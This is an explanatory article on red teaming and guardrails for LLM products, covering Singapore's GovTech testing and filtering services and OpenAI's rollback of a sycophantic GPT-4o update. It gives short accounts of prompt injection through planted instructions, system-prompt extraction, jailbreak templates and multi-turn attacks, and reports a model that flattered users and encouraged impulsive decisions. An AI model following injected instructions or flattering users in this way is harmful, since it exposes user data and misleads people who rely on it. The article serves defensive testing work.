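# Guardrails and red teaming for deployed LLM applications

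## What red teaming and guardrails are, and what each can measure

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model or an application, with permission, to find its failures before others do. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions while people use a product, and can block, change or redirect them. Companies apply both to products built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both can be used before or after release, although red teaming is usually associated with the period before and guardrails with the period after.

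A safeguard is any protective measure, including guardrails, access limits, monitoring, and safety training. Safety training changes the main model so that it declines harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests, though testers use different exact thresholds.

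Some writers also call trained refusals guardrails. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, distinguishes rails "embedded" in a model by training from "programmable" ones that run around it. The narrower sense, which covers only checks outside the model, is more useful because it reflects who can change a safeguard. The developer, the company that trains the model, mostly controls safety training. The deployer, the company that builds or runs an application on the model, can add or rewrite an outside check without changing the model. (One company can be both.) The survey *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) likewise treats operation at runtime as the advantage of guardrails over methods that alter training data or the model's architecture.

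### Attacking a model and attacking an application

A bare model takes in text and returns text. An application adds standing instructions from the deployer (the system prompt), documents to search, tools to call and, often, guardrails. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. One application that processed video used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software, which could have let a crafted file reach internal resources. In another operation, the team identified an application's internal functions, planted instructions that led it to write a script calling them, and obtained private user data. A test of the bare model would have missed both weaknesses, since a bare model has no video software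 and no user data.

The opposite error is also possible, because an input filter may stop an attack on the product that works on the bare model. Testers do not always know which of the two they are testing. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) notes that most closed models offered through a programming interface come with some built-in protection, such as input and output filters. An attack through such an interface tests the model and its filters together, so the attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, applies to the combination.

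Red teams also differ in what they count as a failure. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* distinguishes security red teaming, which covers attacks on confidentiality, integrity or availability, from content red teaming, which covers outputs that break the model's expected behaviour, such as bigoted text, instructions for crime, or a promise made in the owner's name. Security red teaming needs people with a security background, while content red teaming needs lawyers, ethicists or other experts who can judge the harm.

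Not every red-teaming scenario needs an attacker. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users, such as a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content that an innocent user triggers by accident is probably worse than the same content produced by a jailbreak, and they criticize most safety research for looking only at jailbreaks.

### Early history

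*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red teaming to US military simulations of the 1960s, which were used to anticipate Soviet threats. Computer security later adopted the idea, with teams that break into their own organisation's networks and report how they did it.

With language models the work became systematic around 2022. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company took down after hostile users had drawn racist tweets out of it, and looked for a way to find such oversights in advance. They gave the attacker's part to a second language model. It wrote half a million questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive replies: 3.7%, or 18,444 failures. (A classifier is a model that assigns content to a category,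 usually through a score and a threshold.)

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic relied on people instead. They had 324 crowdworkers converse with models of several sizes, which produced 38,961 attacks. They defined red teaming as both probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating it. Of the four kinds of model they tested, the hardest to attack generated sixteen answers to each message, ranked them with a separate scoring model trained on red-team data, and showed only the two least harmful. That ranking step fits the definition of a guardrail, though the term was not yet common. The system tended to stay harmless by being evasive, which is the usual fault of guardrails.

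Purpose-built guardrails followed in 2023. NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the model and applies rules written by the application's developer. Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Its training data also came from red teaming. Meta's researchers took opening prompts from the Anthropic attacks, had a Llama model write answers, and asked their in-house red team to label the 13,997 resulting pairs. Only 89 of the prompts fell under suicide and self-harm. The set also had no examples of conversations that gradually turn harmful, because the researchers discarded the later turns of each conversation.

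### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and email a summary to a colleague. An application with a full set of guardrails would check this request at several points.

An **input check** inspects the employee's message before the model runs. In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input rail can reject the message, which ends processing, or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. The application can also fall back to a less capable model for a flagged request instead of refusing it.

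**Retrieved documents.** The application searches the company's files and pulls out the invoice. The invoice's text comes from outside and may contain a prompt injection, meaning planted instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them. A check at this point can drop or clean the passage before the model gets it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, and that private information in the input may appear in the output.

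The model now receives the request, the invoice and the system prompt together, and its safety training may keep it from following harmful instructions. Some toolkits also steer the conversation at this stage. With NeMo Guardrails, for example, a deployer can set a polite refusal in advance as the reply to any political question.

An output check inspects the draft summary before the employee sees it. It can block the draft, redact an account number or substitute a standard message. It can also compare the draft with its source. NeMo's fact-checking rail uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports the answer, and Rebedea and colleagues measured its overall accuracy at 80% on a set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers. A check with that accuracy would catch many invented invoice totals but miss a fair number.

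**Tool calls.** The model proposes to send an email, with a recipient and a body. An output check on the visible summary would not cover the recipient's address, so the call needs its own check. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* places such checks before and after an action. The application can refuse the call, allow only addresses inside the company, or pause and ask the employee to confirm. Asking the employee makes the most sense here because nobody can reliably take back a sent email. The result of a tool call usually returns to the model as new text, which the application should treat as untrusted, like the invoice.

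**Logging.** The application records the request, the scores and the decisions. Staff can use the log to find mistakes, adjust thresholds and choose what to attack next, but logging does not block anything.

Few products have the whole chain of checks. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common. A plain chatbot needs these two, and an assistant that opens documents and sends emails also needs the checks between them.

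### Rules, classifiers and LLM judges

A guardrail can be as simple as a fixed rule in code, such as a pattern that matches payment-card numbers or a list of permitted recipients. A rule always gives the same result for the same input and takes very little computation. It fails on cases its author did not foresee, such as a card number spelled out in words.

Classifiers handle more variety. Llama Guard takes in the conversation and a written list of forbidden categories, and its first output word is "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" serves as the score, and the deployer sets the threshold above which text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more of the harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard on the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, largely to keep running costs down, since a guardrail adds cost and delay to every request.

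An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives an item and a question about it. The moderation rails in NeMo Guardrails work this way. A judge can apply a new policy as soon as it is written, but this requires another call to a large model. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a guard built on an LLM has no guaranteed reliability, because its results depend on how well the model understands the categories. Judges and classifiers overlap, and Llama Guard, which accepts new categories in its prompt, has features of both.

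Red teams score their attacks with the same kinds of tools that guardrails use, including classifiers and LLM judges, and this can hide failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues find LLM judges adequate for spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where they bring in experts. If a team scores its attacks with the same classifier that the product uses as its guardrail, a harmful answer that the classifier wrongly passes will count as a failed attack in the test and as a harmless answer in production, so neither record will show the error.

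### Before and after release

The two practices compare as follows.

| | Red teaming | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What makes this system fail, and how? | Should this request, document, answer or action go through? |
| Timing | In campaigns, mostly before release | On every request while the product runs |
| Who does it | In-house specialists, outside experts, crowdworkers, attacking models | Software that the developer or deployer configures; staff may review some flags |
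| Result produced | Examples of failure; a success rate for the attacks tried | A decision on each item, often with a score, and a log |
| Typical failure | Missing an attack that nobody tried | Passing a harmful item or stopping a harmless one |

Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, the documentation page for the open-source red-teaming tool DeepTeam, tells users to find their vulnerabilities first and then switch on guardrails "to prevent them in production". OpenAI's *Red teaming* also places the practice before deployment. The software company Red Hat likewise describes adversarial tests followed by runtime guardrails.

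This order makes sense because a failure is easier to fix before users encounter it. But people continue to attack products after release. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite outside researchers who found that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the pieces in which they arrived. In *Adaptive Guardrails*, the software firm Promptfoo describes a product it sells that generates filtering policies from red-team findings. The customer regenerates the policies after each new scan. This vendor's account of its own product includes no measure of how well the filters stop attacks that the scan did not include.

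Before release, somebody has to collect examples for testing the guardrails, choose a threshold and measure the errors. Meta's researchers set aside a quarter of their labelled data to evaluate Llama Guard. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* documents a function that runs messages through the configured checks without generating an answer from the model, so that a deployer can test the checks separately. A red team that attacks the finished application also attacks its guardrails.

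### What a red team can establish

A single successful attempt by a red team proves that a failure is possible. NVIDIA describes this proof as the aim of red teaming and adds that red teaming does not set out to quantify security. Bullwinkel and colleagues list what remains unknown after a prompt has produced a harmful answer: how likely that prompt or a similar one is to do so again, why it worked, and, where the policy is vague, whether the answer counts as harmful. Repeating the prompt helps to estimate the likelihood. In a test for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and counted the results, which gives a rate for those prompts but not for others.

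A test with no successful attacks is harder to interpret. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of succeeding, and all of them fail. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^1000, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 0.003, so the team can put a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate. This does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.1%, 37% of such tests would still produce no successes, and at 0.3%, a million attempts by real attackers would produce about 3,000 successes.

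Even this bound holds only for attacks like those in the sample. Perez and colleagues say that a run without failures is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". In their tests, the same chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the first batch of questions, but to over 40% once the attacking model had trained on what worked. By then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", so the higher figure mostly reflects one weakness.

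It is also doubtful that the attacks are independent. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers wrote some 80% of the attacks, and some repeatedly filled in a template. Ganguli and colleagues also knew that their published set of nearly 39,000 attacks lacked requests for the model to play a malevolent role, which had produced harmful output when coworkers tried the models informally. A determined opponent will also use adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the defence, and no calculation from a fixed list covers those.

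Since nobody can guarantee that a model is safe, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft recommend rounds of attack and repair to raise the cost of an attack, ideally above what the attacker stands to gain. They add that a repair can introduce new risks, so earlier results can't be assumed to hold without retesting. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues accept red teaming as one useful tool among several, but say that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The calculation above at least supports the view that readers can learn very little from a company's report of "no successful attacks" unless it also gives the number and kind of attempts and the version tested.

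### What a guardrail's error rates mean

The calculation is different for a guardrail because nearly all of its traffic is harmless. Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, which are called false positives.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (999,900) | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

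Of about 5,095 flags, 95 are correct, which is under 2%. The share is this low because harmful requests are rare. Catching all 100 of them would leave it at about 2%, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 16%. If one request in a hundred were harmful, about two-thirds of the original guardrail's flags would be correct.

Published test results can mislead for this reason. Rebedea and colleagues tested NeMo's moderation rails with the model GPT-3.5 Turbo on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. The model alone blocked 93% of the harmful prompts. With the rails, the system blocked close to 99% of them and 2% of the helpful ones, so about 98% of its blocks were correct. At the same rates, with the traffic in the table, the system would block 99 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, and about one block in 200 would be correct.

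How a deployer should respond to a flag depends on these proportions. In the first example, blocking every flagged request turns away about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. Suspending every account that sent a flagged request would be indefensible. Fallback harms an innocent user much less, and a second, slower check is practical for 5,000 requests, though it might not be for a million.

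Stacking guardrails increases false positives. Confident AI's *LLM Guardrails for Data Leakage, Prompt Injection, and More* estimates that five guards of 90% accuracy each will produce a false positive 40% of the time. The figure assumes that each guard wrongly flags one harmless item in ten and that their errors are unrelated. Defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safeguards so that one failure does not by itself cause harm, also relies on the safeguards' misses being unrelated. Two unrelated checks that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25%, but would raise about 10,000 false alarms in the example instead of 5,000. In practice, a disguised attack that gets past one language model often gets past another, so the reduction in misses is usually smaller.

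The log contains no flags for the five missed requests. A reviewer who drew 10,000 unflagged requests at random would expect to find 0.05 of them, so the review would probably find none. To find misses, the deployer can wait for a complaint or use red teaming, which means sending in attacks already known to be harmful and counting how many get through.

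## Testing and filtering in Singapore's public-service applications

A company or agency that builds an application on someone else's model usually cannot retrain the model, but it is still responsible for what the application tells people, as Air Canada learned in a dispute over a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent the following months asking for a refund, which Air Canada refused.

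British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada had denied liability for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for all of it. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

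The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so it may not have been an LLM. But LLM applications can fail in the same way, and the usual safety tests would not catch the error. Moffatt did not attack the chatbot, and its answer was polite and relevant, with nothing for a toxicity filter to flag. To find the error, a tester would have had to ask ordinary questions about fares and compare the answers with the airline's policy.

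### From a list of risks to a set of tests

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, offers other agencies a testing service called Litmus and a guardrail service called Sentinel. Both followed an internal pilot on two public-facing chatbots. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) use this pilot in *Measuring What Matters* to explain how an organisation can test its own applications.

Goh and colleagues advise organisations to start by listing risks, drawing on published frameworks and asking how each risk would show up in their own products. A maker of aerospace parts may care much more about wrong technical answers than about hateful text, while the priorities for a companion chatbot are the reverse. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff then review the list. Two risks need separate entries only if they call for different remedies, because a longer list takes more work to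 maintain.

GovTech's own list has three main categories. Undesirable content includes hateful and sexual text. Specialised advice covers unqualified legal, financial or medical guidance, which people may trust more because it comes from a government chatbot. The list includes political content because the public service has to remain apolitical. Some entries have severity levels, so discriminatory language might lead to a warning and outright hate speech to a ban. None of the three categories obviously covers a chatbot that misstates its own agency's rules, which was Air Canada's problem.

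The team then writes prompts for each risk. Each prompt should target only one risk, so that testers can tell what a failure means, and should resemble what local users would write. GovTech wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. Testers can skip tests that do not apply. For a chatbot that teaches biology, for example, they can leave out the medical-advice tests because the chatbot is supposed to answer medical questions.

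The tests run through a single programming interface against the finished application, including its system prompt, document search and guardrails. Testers examine only inputs and outputs, much as a user would, so the same tests can run on applications with different internals. This also means that a failed test does not show which component was at fault.

Judging the answers is harder. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner doesn't want it to discuss self-harm. A kind and harmless answer about self-harm would pass a general safety classifier but still break the owner's rule. The researchers therefore often count refusal as the safe result, and they found that an LLM judge detected refusals best across their two chatbots. They also recommend checking the judge against human labels.

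The safety score is the share of prompts that get a safe response, or one minus the attack success rate. A chatbot that refused every message would get a perfect score, so usefulness needs a separate test. Goh and colleagues set no general pass mark, but suggest treating the first result as a baseline, reading the failures, and deciding whether the organisation can tolerate them. They aim only for a rough estimate of how the application holds up against simple or common attacks by a reasonably knowledgeable user. They report that the pilot exposed problems early enough for developers to deal with them before release, but they publish no scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

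### Matching guardrails to the failures

GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026) describes Litmus and Sentinel as the two main components of the AI Guardian suite, and says that Litmus results help agencies decide which guardrails they need. An early GovTech list, written while Sentinel was in closed beta, shows the guardrails an agency could choose from. The test messages in the table are made-up examples for an imaginary chatbot about housing grants.

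| Risk | A message that would test for it | Guardrail in the early list |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, sexual or violent text | An insult in local slang about a neighbour's ethnic group | LionGuard, on input and output |
| Jailbreak or prompt injection | A forbidden request inside an attack template | PromptGuard, on input |
| Use outside the application's purpose | A request for a computer program | Off-Topic, on input |
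| Disclosure of the system prompt | A request to repeat the hidden instructions | System-Prompt-Leakage, on output (then "coming soon") |
| Exposure of personal data | A message with an identity-card number | Cloak, on input and output |
| Wrong statement of the grant rules | An ordinary question with a known answer | None |

The last row shows a gap in the list. In its introduction to Sentinel, GovTech includes hallucination (inventing false information) among the risks Sentinel covers, but none of the five guardrails compares an answer with the agency's documents. GovTech may have added such a check since then.

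Each guardrail returns its own score. In a sample result from GovTech's beta documentation, one message scored 0.98 for jailbreaking, 0.29 for being off topic, and zero in every category of LionGuard, the content filter. An agency that had switched on only LionGuard would have let this message through.

After adding guardrails, the agency runs the tests again. Litmus can run automatically whenever developers change the application's code, which matters because a new system prompt or document source can undo an earlier fix. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, includes separate tests of input filters as well as tests of the application's final output. Testing the filters separately shows whether the filter or the model stopped an attack, which is hard to tell when testing only from outside.

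GovTech's researchers suggest using LionGuard both to filter messages in a live application and to detect unsafe answers during a test. An agency that used it for both would need human reviewers or a different judge for the retest, because LionGuard would again miss the unsafe answers it had missed as a filter.

It is not entirely clear how far the two services have developed. GovTech's product pages, *Litmus* and *Sentinel*, are both still labelled "Proof of concept", but they were last updated in May 2025. Other accounts suggest regular use. Thian, in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, reports that agencies can reach approved commercial models through a government platform with Sentinel's guardrails built in. None of these accounts gives the number of applications that use either service, or how often the filters are wrong on live traffic.

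### Training a filter before there are any users

The off-topic guardrail addresses a problem that most deployers have. A chatbot about healthcare policy will often write a computer program if asked. The request is harmless, but the agency does not want to offer that service, and other off-topic questions may draw out medical or legal advice. A classifier could catch such requests if it had examples to learn from, but the application has no users before release and therefore no examples.

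Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, used GPT-4o to generate examples of on-topic and off-topic messages. They first defined a message as off topic if it is irrelevant to the purpose set out in the system prompt, and listed difficult cases, including very short messages, mixed languages and deliberate attempts to get around the limits. They then had GPT-4o generate system prompts for many kinds of application, with relevant and irrelevant user messages for each. To keep the examples varied, they changed the subject, length and style and inserted random seed words. This produced more than two million pairs of prompts and messages, half on topic and half off topic, though the experiments used only a small part of them.

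The last step was to train a classifier on the pairs. It takes the system prompt and the user's message together and outputs the probability that the message is off topic. Because the system prompt is part of the input, one classifier can serve many applications without retraining. Chua and colleagues built two versions. The cross-encoder processes both texts as a single sequence, while the bi-encoder turns each text into numbers separately and then compares them.

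On 17,201 held-out pairs, the cross-encoder had a precision of 0.99 (99% of the messages it flagged were off topic) and a recall of 0.99 (it flagged 99% of the off-topic messages). The bi-encoder had the same precision and a recall of 0.95. A simpler method, which measured the similarity between the two texts in each pair without training on the task, caught only 42% of off-topic messages.

The gain over a general-purpose model was much smaller. GPT-4o Mini, given no training examples, reached a precision of 0.95 and the same recall of 0.99. If the held-out set was evenly split like the full dataset, GPT-4o Mini wrongly flagged about 5% of relevant messages, compared with about 1% for the cross-encoder. The difference still matters in a public service, where most people ask about the right subject and each false alarm turns one of them away. The trained classifiers are also small, and each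 handled around 2,000 pairs a minute on one modest graphics processor.

These scores measure how well the classifiers recognise messages written by GPT-4o. Chua and colleagues got similar results with messages written by Gemini, Claude and Llama models, but those are machine-written too. Real people misspell words, leave out the subject, and send follow-ups such as "what about my mother?", which make sense only after the previous message. The study did not cover multi-turn conversations and was mainly in English.

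A further experiment suggests that the near-perfect scores may not hold on other data. The researchers paired harmful prompts from existing collections with random system prompts, reasoning that a request for something dangerous is off topic for almost any specialised application. The bi-encoder caught 99% of the prompts from one collection, HarmBench, and 86% of those from a set of harmful Singaporean texts. The cross-encoder caught 83% and 74%, although it had done better on the synthetic data. Random pairing also leaves out harmful requests that are on topic, such as a question to a medicines chatbot about a fatal dose, which an off-topic filter is not designed to stop.

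GovTech has used the guardrail internally since September 2024. Chua and colleagues say that typical thresholds lie between 0.4 and 0.6, based on internal user studies. They recommend that deployers label a sample of real queries after release and retrain the guardrail on them. They treat the version trained on synthetic data as a starting point, which seems right given the evidence. They do not report its error rates on real queries, which would be the best test of the method.

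### Local language

Singlish mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and has its own slang and abbreviations. A filter trained mostly on standard English can miss Singlish insults or sexual remarks. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of unsafe messages with Singaporean slang that got past both GPT-4.1 nano's safety training and OpenAI's moderation filter.

LionGuard 2 is a small classifier that scores text in six categories of harm. An OpenAI model first converts each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, which the classifier takes as input. The classifier takes up 3.2 megabytes, and retraining it takes under two minutes. The training set has 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are comments from Singaporean online forums. To label the texts, the researchers compared six language models with six human annotators and used the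 three models that agreed best with the annotators.

The table gives some of the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one figure out of 100. The Singlish and Tamil texts come from RabakBench, a Singaporean test set. BeaverTails and OpenAI's set are general English collections.

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil | BeaverTails | OpenAI's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
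| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | not supported | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 65.4 | 77.1 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 51.3 | 74.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 77.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 68.2 | 82.2 |

LionGuard 2 leads by more than 18 points on Singlish but comes last on OpenAI's English set, and two of the general filters beat it on Tamil. Its Singlish score alone would be a poor reason for an agency with many Tamil-speaking users to choose it.

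The local data explains most of the advantage. With the same design, training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for training on public English datasets alone. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil texts to the Singlish data lowered the score on RabakBench's Tamil texts from 50.9 to 23.1. The researchers suspect that the translating model softened the offensive language or missed its context.

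The comparison favours LionGuard 2 because the same four researchers made both it and RabakBench. Both also use GovTech's categories of harm, whereas the other companies designed their filters around different definitions. A separate red-teaming exercise, in which native speakers put together 391 test cases, produced a narrower lead over the nearest competitor, at 2.4% in Chinese and 8.3% in Malay. The finding that local data helps is still convincing, because the training experiment compares versions of the same classifier.

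### Outside testers and whole applications

GovTech tested its own chatbots. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out what outside testers could do. The pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the rules. Tests had to cover an application that was live or on its way to release, not just the underlying model, and the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

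One finding was that the risks depend heavily on the use. A clinic can tolerate fewer errors than a customer-service desk, so a single pass mark would make little sense. Whole applications also have more places to fail than models alone. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This limits automated services such as Litmus, which can run thousands of prompts but still need someone to decide what counts as a wrong answer.

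The case study closest to Moffatt's complaint is AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), which covers a public-facing chatbot. The risks it listed included abuse, violence, hallucination and over-refusal, which here meant declining a relevant question that the chatbot had the information to answer. A chatbot that answers only when its documents clearly support the answer will hallucinate less but refuse more reasonable questions. The participants had no standard robustness benchmark to compare their results with.

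The pilot's organisers wanted to encourage a market for outside testing, so their favourable view of the pilot should be read with some caution. According to the OECD, it became a permanent programme in July 2025.

Most of the methods above deal with text, but applications that can act also need limits on their access. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reports on a written parliamentary reply from October 2026. In it, digital minister Josephine Teo said that before deploying an AI agent in the public service, the government considers which systems and data the agent can reach, what it is allowed to do, and the consequences of an unauthorised action.

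### One gate or two

A deployer with a working classifier still has to choose a threshold and decide whether to check the model's answers as well as users' requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) measures how these choices change the behaviour of a complete system. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for whatever judgement a developer specifies, in this case whether a text is harmful. The study appears to be independent, since both researchers work at the University of Southern California and list no affiliation with TypeSafe AI, but the paper has no statement on funding or competing interests.

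They placed Jev around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and used 970 prompts. Of these, 520 harmful ones came from the collection AdvBench. Another 200 harmful and 250 safe ones came from XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble dangerous ones on purpose ("What is suicide?"). They compared three arrangements:

- The model ran alone.
- An input gate blocked any prompt with a harm score of 0.5 or more.
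- A tiered gate blocked prompts at 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3 without further checks. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, and Jev scored that answer without the prompt and blocked it at 0.5 or more.

| | AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful XSTest prompts answered | All harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 349 of 520 | 178 of 200 | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
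| Input gate | 2 of 520 | 15 of 200 | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| Tiered gate | 3 of 520 | 37 of 200 | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

The input gate stopped nearly all the harmful requests, but it also rejected about one in nine safe prompts. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, since few of their questions look as suspicious as XSTest's. The gate blocked almost all the harmful prompts in AdvBench but let through 7.5% of those in XSTest. Neither dataset includes attackers who adapt to the filter.

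"Answered" means only that the user received something other than a refusal. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and judged 34 of them harmful. The measure probably makes the tiered gate in particular look worse than it is, because the paper's counts imply that 29 of the gate's 40 answers had passed the output check, and some of those may have been harmless replies to badly phrased questions.

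The output check added little. Without it, the tiered gate would have answered 47 harmful prompts instead of 40 and refused 4 safe ones instead of 10. Of the 13 answers it blocked, the researchers judged 6 to be safe. Wrongful refusals fell mostly because the tiered gate blocked fewer prompts at the start, which a single gate can also do. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the single input gate's threshold to 0.765, it refused the same share of safe prompts as the tiered gate (4.0%) and answered slightly fewer of the harmful ones (4.6% compared with 5.6%).

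Tuning all three thresholds of the tiered gate brought that figure down to 3.9%, but the researchers had chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used for scoring. They then chose new thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The best tiered policy used no output review, and both arrangements answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of safe ones. The researchers had picked the thresholds to keep refusals under 10%. Some of the excess may be chance, because the test portion had only about 100 safe prompts, but a deployer who tunes a filter on a similarly small set should expect errors of this size after release.

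## ChatGPT's safeguards for users in distress

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. As with Air Canada's chatbot, nobody had attacked the system. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

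### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. OpenAI adjusts its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

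Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence about the new version:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

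None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but the company had not made that work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. Red teaming was for frontier models and risky new kinds of products, and a change to an existing model's personality would not obviously qualify.

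OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured users' approval, which had helped to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well in the test.

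By the Sunday after the release, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the effect without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and describe known limitations with each update. The company acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

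### Why long conversations are different

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with sympathy. ChatGPT also refers people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line. Classifiers block answers that go against this training, with stronger protection for minors and logged-out users.

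These safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. OpenAI wrote that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not explain the cause, but one plausible factor is that the model processes earlier messages along with each new one, so a long, intimate history can also influence its answer.

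A test made of single prompts starts a new conversation each time and never reaches the point where the safeguard weakens. It would understate the risk to a heavy user even if nothing weakened. Suppose a model answers 99.9% of messages about self-harm safely and its errors are independent. The test would report 99.9%, but a person who sent 300 such messages would have a 26% chance of receiving at least one unsafe answer. (Attackers can also spread a forbidden request over many turns, a tactic that returns in FAR.AI's comparison of four models.)

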